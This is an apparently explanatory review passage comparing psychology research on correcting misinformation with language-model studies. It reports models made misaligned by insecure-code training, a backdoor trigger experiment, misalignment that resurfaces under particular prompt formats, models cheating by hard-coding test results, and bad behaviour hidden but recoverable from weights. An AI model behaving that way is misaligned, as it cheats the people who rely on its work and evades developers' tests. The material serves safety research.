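Someone who learns that the warehouse closet was empty no longer has an explanation for the explosions, unless they are also given another cause, such as arson. In Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiments, readers who got both a correction and an alternative explanation did about as well as readers who had never seen the false detail. Later studies usually found that an alternative reduced reliance on the false detail but didn't end it, according to *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021).

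Kan and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind with about 250 students each. In the first, students read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly. Some corrections said that this was wrong, while others said only that the police had corrected the earlier information about the passengers. Some also gave an alternative, that the passengers were schoolchildren. The second experiment used a burglary and a false claim that the thieves had taken a minivan.

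| Correction | Mentions of elderly passengers, out of 6 | Said the passengers were elderly (%) | Said the minivan was stolen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the error and gives an alternative | 0.20 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Gives an alternative only | 0.22 | 4.9 | 14.6 |
| Names the error only | 0.81 | 38.1 | 2.3 |
| Does neither | 2.78 | 95.6 | 66.0 |
| No correction | 2.7 | 96.7 | – |
| Never exposed to the claim | 0.0 | 2.2 | – |

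The last column has two gaps because the published figures for those groups repeat the minibus percentages, which are impossible in groups of 43.

In the minibus story, a vague correction with no alternative had no effect. By the formula in the previous section, a correction that only named the error left about 30 percent of the false claim's influence, and one that also gave an alternative left about 7 percent. Students who got both the correction and the alternative were not detectably different from those who had never seen the claim. Because a small study can easily miss a small difference, Kan and colleagues also tested whether the two groups' scores were close enough to count as equal. The scores met that test in the burglary experiment but not in the minibus experiment.

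Outside the laboratory, there is often no credible alternative explanation. Investigators may know that the closet was empty long before they know what caused the fire.

The nearest machine counterpart is replacing a bad record with a corrected one, instead of only deleting it, which let MemoRepair rebuild more of an agent's memory. The reason is different, though, because the software needs a value to calculate with, while a reader seems to need a cause that makes sense of the story. For a model's weights, the counterpart is further training on the true fact, which an experiment below tested.

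### Warnings and repetition

Warning people that they may encounter false information also reduces their reliance on it. *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) summarizes research in which a warning combined with an alternative explanation worked better than either alone. But people seldom get a warning before they encounter a particular false claim.

For a language model, the obvious counterpart is an instruction. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes tests with users' mathematics questions that contained wrong equations. Telling the models to correct misinformation was not enough, even on questions they could answer when the errors were absent. Park and colleagues gave instructions about withdrawn evidence after the withdrawal, and these also helped only a little.

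Operators of AI systems can clean a message before an agent reads it, whereas a person has usually understood a false sentence before any correction arrives. In the simulated Reddit discussions described earlier, the agents never read the original wording of the hostile messages, and cleaning those messages before the software summarised them removed almost all of their measured effect.

Buczel and colleagues cite evidence that several retractions worked better than one when people had read the false claim several times, but not when they had read it only once.

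More corrective training is a rough machine equivalent of repetition. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned in other conversations too. They then trained it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. After 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, as if it were writing code, 0.41 percent were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Most of the misaligned answers were to two of the eight questions.

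That remnant is small, but much more remained when they mixed the good and bad examples into one training set. With 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary answers were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when the model had to answer as a Python string. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

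### Explaining the error, or telling a story

A bare retraction leaves readers wondering why anyone made the false claim. They might accept the correction more easily if they knew the claim was a lie or a mistake. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, tested this on 365 Americans, using the warehouse fire story rewritten as a series of tweets. One group read no correction, and another read a plain one. Two more groups read a correction that also explained the false claim as either a deliberate lie or an honest error.

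All three corrections reduced references to the paint and gas, but there was no evidence that either explanation improved on the plain correction. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, gave the same result. In an earlier study by Green and Donahue, readers thought worse of an author who had lied than of one who had made a mistake, but the false report influenced their beliefs equally in both cases.

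Presenting corrections as stories also failed to help, although communicators often recommend it. *You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) reports three experiments with 2,279 people in total and plans fixed in advance. The plain version of one correction was that a rotten power pole had fallen and started a wildfire. The story version followed a fire chief who inspected the scene, found the pole and noticed the rot. The other experiments used common myths and politically controversial claims. Some people answered questions immediately and others two days later, in case stories mainly helped people remember the correction.

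The story versions worked no better than the non-story versions in any of the three experiments. Because both versions contained the same essential facts, the experiments tested only the effect of format. A story that also supplies a missing cause could still work better than a bare denial, for the same reason that an alternative explanation does.

No one seems to have tested either technique directly on language models. The closest to explaining an error is training on insecure code examples in which the user asks for vulnerable code for a class, which gives an innocent reason for the bad answer. Earlier work found that this training did not make models broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-4.1 on ordinary questions, but when they worded the questions like the classroom requests, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

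### Inoculating people

Inoculation began as a way to protect people's attitudes from persuasion. It exposes them to a weak version of a misleading argument, along with a refutation, so they have counterarguments ready when they meet a stronger version.

Buczel and colleagues ran an experiment with 137 people, most of them students. Half first read a warning and a story about a supposedly harmful food ingredient, then learned that several research teams had found the ingredient safe. The researchers told this group how far the story had misled them and had them read about how misinformation works. Everyone then read six short reports, some of which contained a false claim and a retraction.

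The retractions came from three kinds of source. In a report about a footballer accused of doping, for example, the source could be the director of an anti-doping committee, who knew the facts and had no reason to lie, the player's manager, who knew the facts but had an interest in the outcome, or a commentator who had good intentions but no inside knowledge.

Without inoculation, all three kinds of retraction reduced reliance on the false claim but did not eliminate it, and none worked detectably better than the others. With inoculation, a retraction from the fully credible source reduced reliance to about the level seen when reports had never contained the claim. Inoculation helped slightly when the retraction came from the commentator and had no clear effect when it came from the manager. It seems to have made people pay attention to who was correcting the claim, so it may do little when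 the only available correction comes from an interested party.

Part of the improvement may have been general caution, since inoculated people also gave fewer answers that fitted the false claim when their report had never mentioned it. Buczel and colleagues also warn that failing to find a difference from people who were never exposed to the claim doesn't prove that its influence had gone.

The closest machine counterpart is the "vaccine" of false memories that Peigné and colleagues gave their agents, which made attacks less likely to succeed. Inoculation prompting works quite differently.

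### Inoculation prompting

Models often learn a useful skill and a bad habit from the same training data. In inoculation prompting, developers explicitly request the bad habit in the training prompts, then leave that request out when people use the model. Two groups described the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

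Their explanation is that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. For example, suppose a model's score for a bad habit equals its only weight, which starts at 1, and the training examples have a score of 10. Ordinary training raises the weight to 10. If an instruction adds 8 to the score while it is present, the score starts at 9, so training raises the weight only to 2. When the instruction is removed, the trained model scores 2 instead of 10.

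This is the same arithmetic that spoiled the repair when an adapter was trained on top of a bad one, but here developers use it on purpose.

In a more serious test, Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code and other data known to cause broad misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The models still wrote insecure code, because the instruction described general malice and not insecure coding specifically.

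The method also worked against a backdoor. Half of the 12,000 coding examples contained a trigger and insecure code, and the rest contained secure code and no trigger. During training, the researchers told the model that it was evil only when the user's message contained "an unusual token". The trigger then caused far fewer misaligned answers. The researchers didn't have to tell the model what the trigger was or mark the poisoned examples. Instructions that left out the idea of a trigger worked much less well, so a developer would have to suspect a backdoor and guess roughly what it does.

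Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on cheating at coding problems, agreeing with users' wrong answers, hostile replies, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It reduced all four without much loss of the skills the developers wanted. They also found they could choose an instruction before training by measuring how strongly it brought out the bad behaviour in the original model. In four of five cases, the correlation between this measure and the instruction's later success was between 0.57 and 0.90.

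The fifth case fits the explanation less well. None of the instructions made one untuned Qwen model cheat before training, but they still reduced its cheating afterwards. Wording could also matter in ways that are hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which the method reduced misalignment from cheating by 75 to 90 percent in production reinforcement learning.

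Reinforcement learning adds a risk because the model learns from its own attempts, and an instruction to misbehave can produce more bad ones. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models trained with inoculation prompts began trying risky advice earlier than models given a different kind of inoculation before reinforcement learning.

### Hidden or removed?

In the one-weight example, the instruction always adds 8, but in a real model, training can also strengthen the link between the instruction and the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that fairly simple prompts could still bring the behaviour out, which is why they distinguish their method from unlearning.

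Dubiński and colleagues showed how strong the link between a training instruction and a behaviour can become. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, each in an unusual format, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31 percent of the time. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven gave Hitler's name at most 1 percent of the time when the instruction was absent. With the instruction present, the rate was close to 100 percent, far above that of the model trained without it. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the behaviour back in some models.

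A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only instructions very close to it restored the behaviour. Training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, also helped. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, repeating the exact inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers about 12 percent of the time after this training, compared with 22 percent after training on another model's answers. Similar and opposite prompts produced no misaligned answers. The benefit did not carry over reliably to other models.

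One response is to use a label that users cannot type. Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter trained to have the bad trait. They freeze this adapter, attach it while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first. This works for behaviour that an instruction can't bring out, such as hate speech that a model refuses to write. It left fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, but the simplest version lost more of the desired trait. Across nine tests, the adapters appeared to offer a better trade-off than the alternatives, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

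Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, instead teach the model a new word for the bad behaviour, use it as the label during training, and delete the word before release. In one test, they trained the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1 on programming answers that hard-coded the expected results, a form of cheating. The table gives percentages for their method, an ordinary inoculation prompt, and GRAFT, which confines bad behaviour to an adapter and then removes the adapter.

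| Training method | Cheats without being asked | Cheats when asked | Writes correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.1 | 93.6 | – |
| Ordinary inoculation prompt, plus clean examples | 5.7 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Deleted new word, plus clean examples | 5.6 | 10.4 | 55.6 |
| GRAFT | 4.7 | 5.0 | 49.9 |

Before this training, the model cheated 40.1 percent of the time when asked to. Training with an ordinary inoculation prompt roughly doubled that rate, although a test that didn't ask the model to cheat would have shown a large improvement.

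Not all the other models responded this way. With the new word deleted, Gemma still cheated 73.7 percent of the time when asked, down from 96.9 percent before training. The method also failed to prevent flattery and harassment. Where it did work, the bad behaviour was still in the weights. An attacker with access to the weights could search for prompts that brought back much of it in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, but not in Qwen. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

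### Continued influence in language models

No one seems to have run the standard warehouse-fire experiment on language models, comparing corrected, uncorrected and never-exposed groups. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) compares people and GPT-3 on a related question, whether statements seem truer after earlier exposure, but it involved no retraction.

The closest experiment is in Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026). They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and matched models on the true versions. They then tested the models on the capitals directly and through a game. The game shows eight cities, and the model answers seven questions about whether the capital is among four of them. A fixed rule turns the answers into a choice of city.

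After 1,000 false statements per fact, the eight tested models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. But in the game, they chose it only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of the time. A model's direct answer was therefore a poor guide to its decisions that depended on the same fact.

The researchers also tried two repairs on a Qwen model. One was to keep training it on text that left out the affected countries, which resembles deleting a false claim without replacing it. This repair didn't work, and in one set of runs the number of prompts that produced a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

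The other repair was to train the model on the true capitals. In three runs where false statements had replaced the true ones, the repaired models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons. But they chose the right city in only 10.8 percent of games, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4 percent after the same extra training.

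The repaired models give the corrected fact but don't use it, which looks like continued influence, but their errors differ from people's. People who have read a retraction go on mentioning the false cause, whereas the repaired models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They also did badly on questions where the true and false capitals were in the same group, so that either belief gave the same answer. They got 39.1 percent of these right, compared with 86.1 percent for the models that had never seen the false statements. The training history seems to have damaged their ability to answer this type of question. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones, the repaired models still won 82.7 percent of games.

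Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment is closer to what happens in people. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight. People also tend to remember the gist of a report longer than its exact figures. But these models received no retraction, so the experiment shows how a false story persists, not how it responds to correction.

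Language models also often fail to identify retracted research. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82 to 88 percent of cases, the models said the article had not been retracted. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful studies 30 times each. It did not mention a retraction or a relevant error in any of the 6,510 assessments.

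People often remember a correction but still rely on the false claim. The models Thelwall tested mostly had a simpler problem, which was that they didn't produce the correction at all. Letting a model look up an article's status could solve this, provided that the model does so and uses the result.

### How far does the comparison go?

Nobody can return a reader to the state they were in before they read a false claim, so psychologists can only compare that reader with people who never saw the claim. Developers can often restore an earlier version of a model or retrain it, so they need corrections mainly when they have no clean version to return to or can't find everything that came from the bad source.

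A person who remembers a correction can use it when the false claim comes up again, but a model that has perfectly unlearned the claim should be no better at rejecting it than one that never encountered it. An agent that finds the claim again may therefore relearn it. Unless the claim was deleted for privacy, an operator might want to remove it from the agent's working memory but keep a separate note that it was false.

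People and models can even tend toward opposite mistakes. People often keep using a claim after losing their reason to believe it, while several of the models in Park and colleagues' tests gave up answers that the remaining evidence still supported. A forceful warning to ignore anything connected with a retracted claim might therefore help a person but make such a model perform worse. We can't tell from the human experiments whether people also make the models' mistake, because those experiments mostly measure how often people refer to the false claim and don't measure whether they abandon conclusions they should keep.

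Inoculation works differently in people and in models. Inoculated people practise rejecting a weak version of a false argument, and should then find it easier to reject a stronger one. Inoculation prompting gives a model a reason to misbehave during training. If a similar prompt appears later, the model may be more likely to misbehave than one that was never inoculated.
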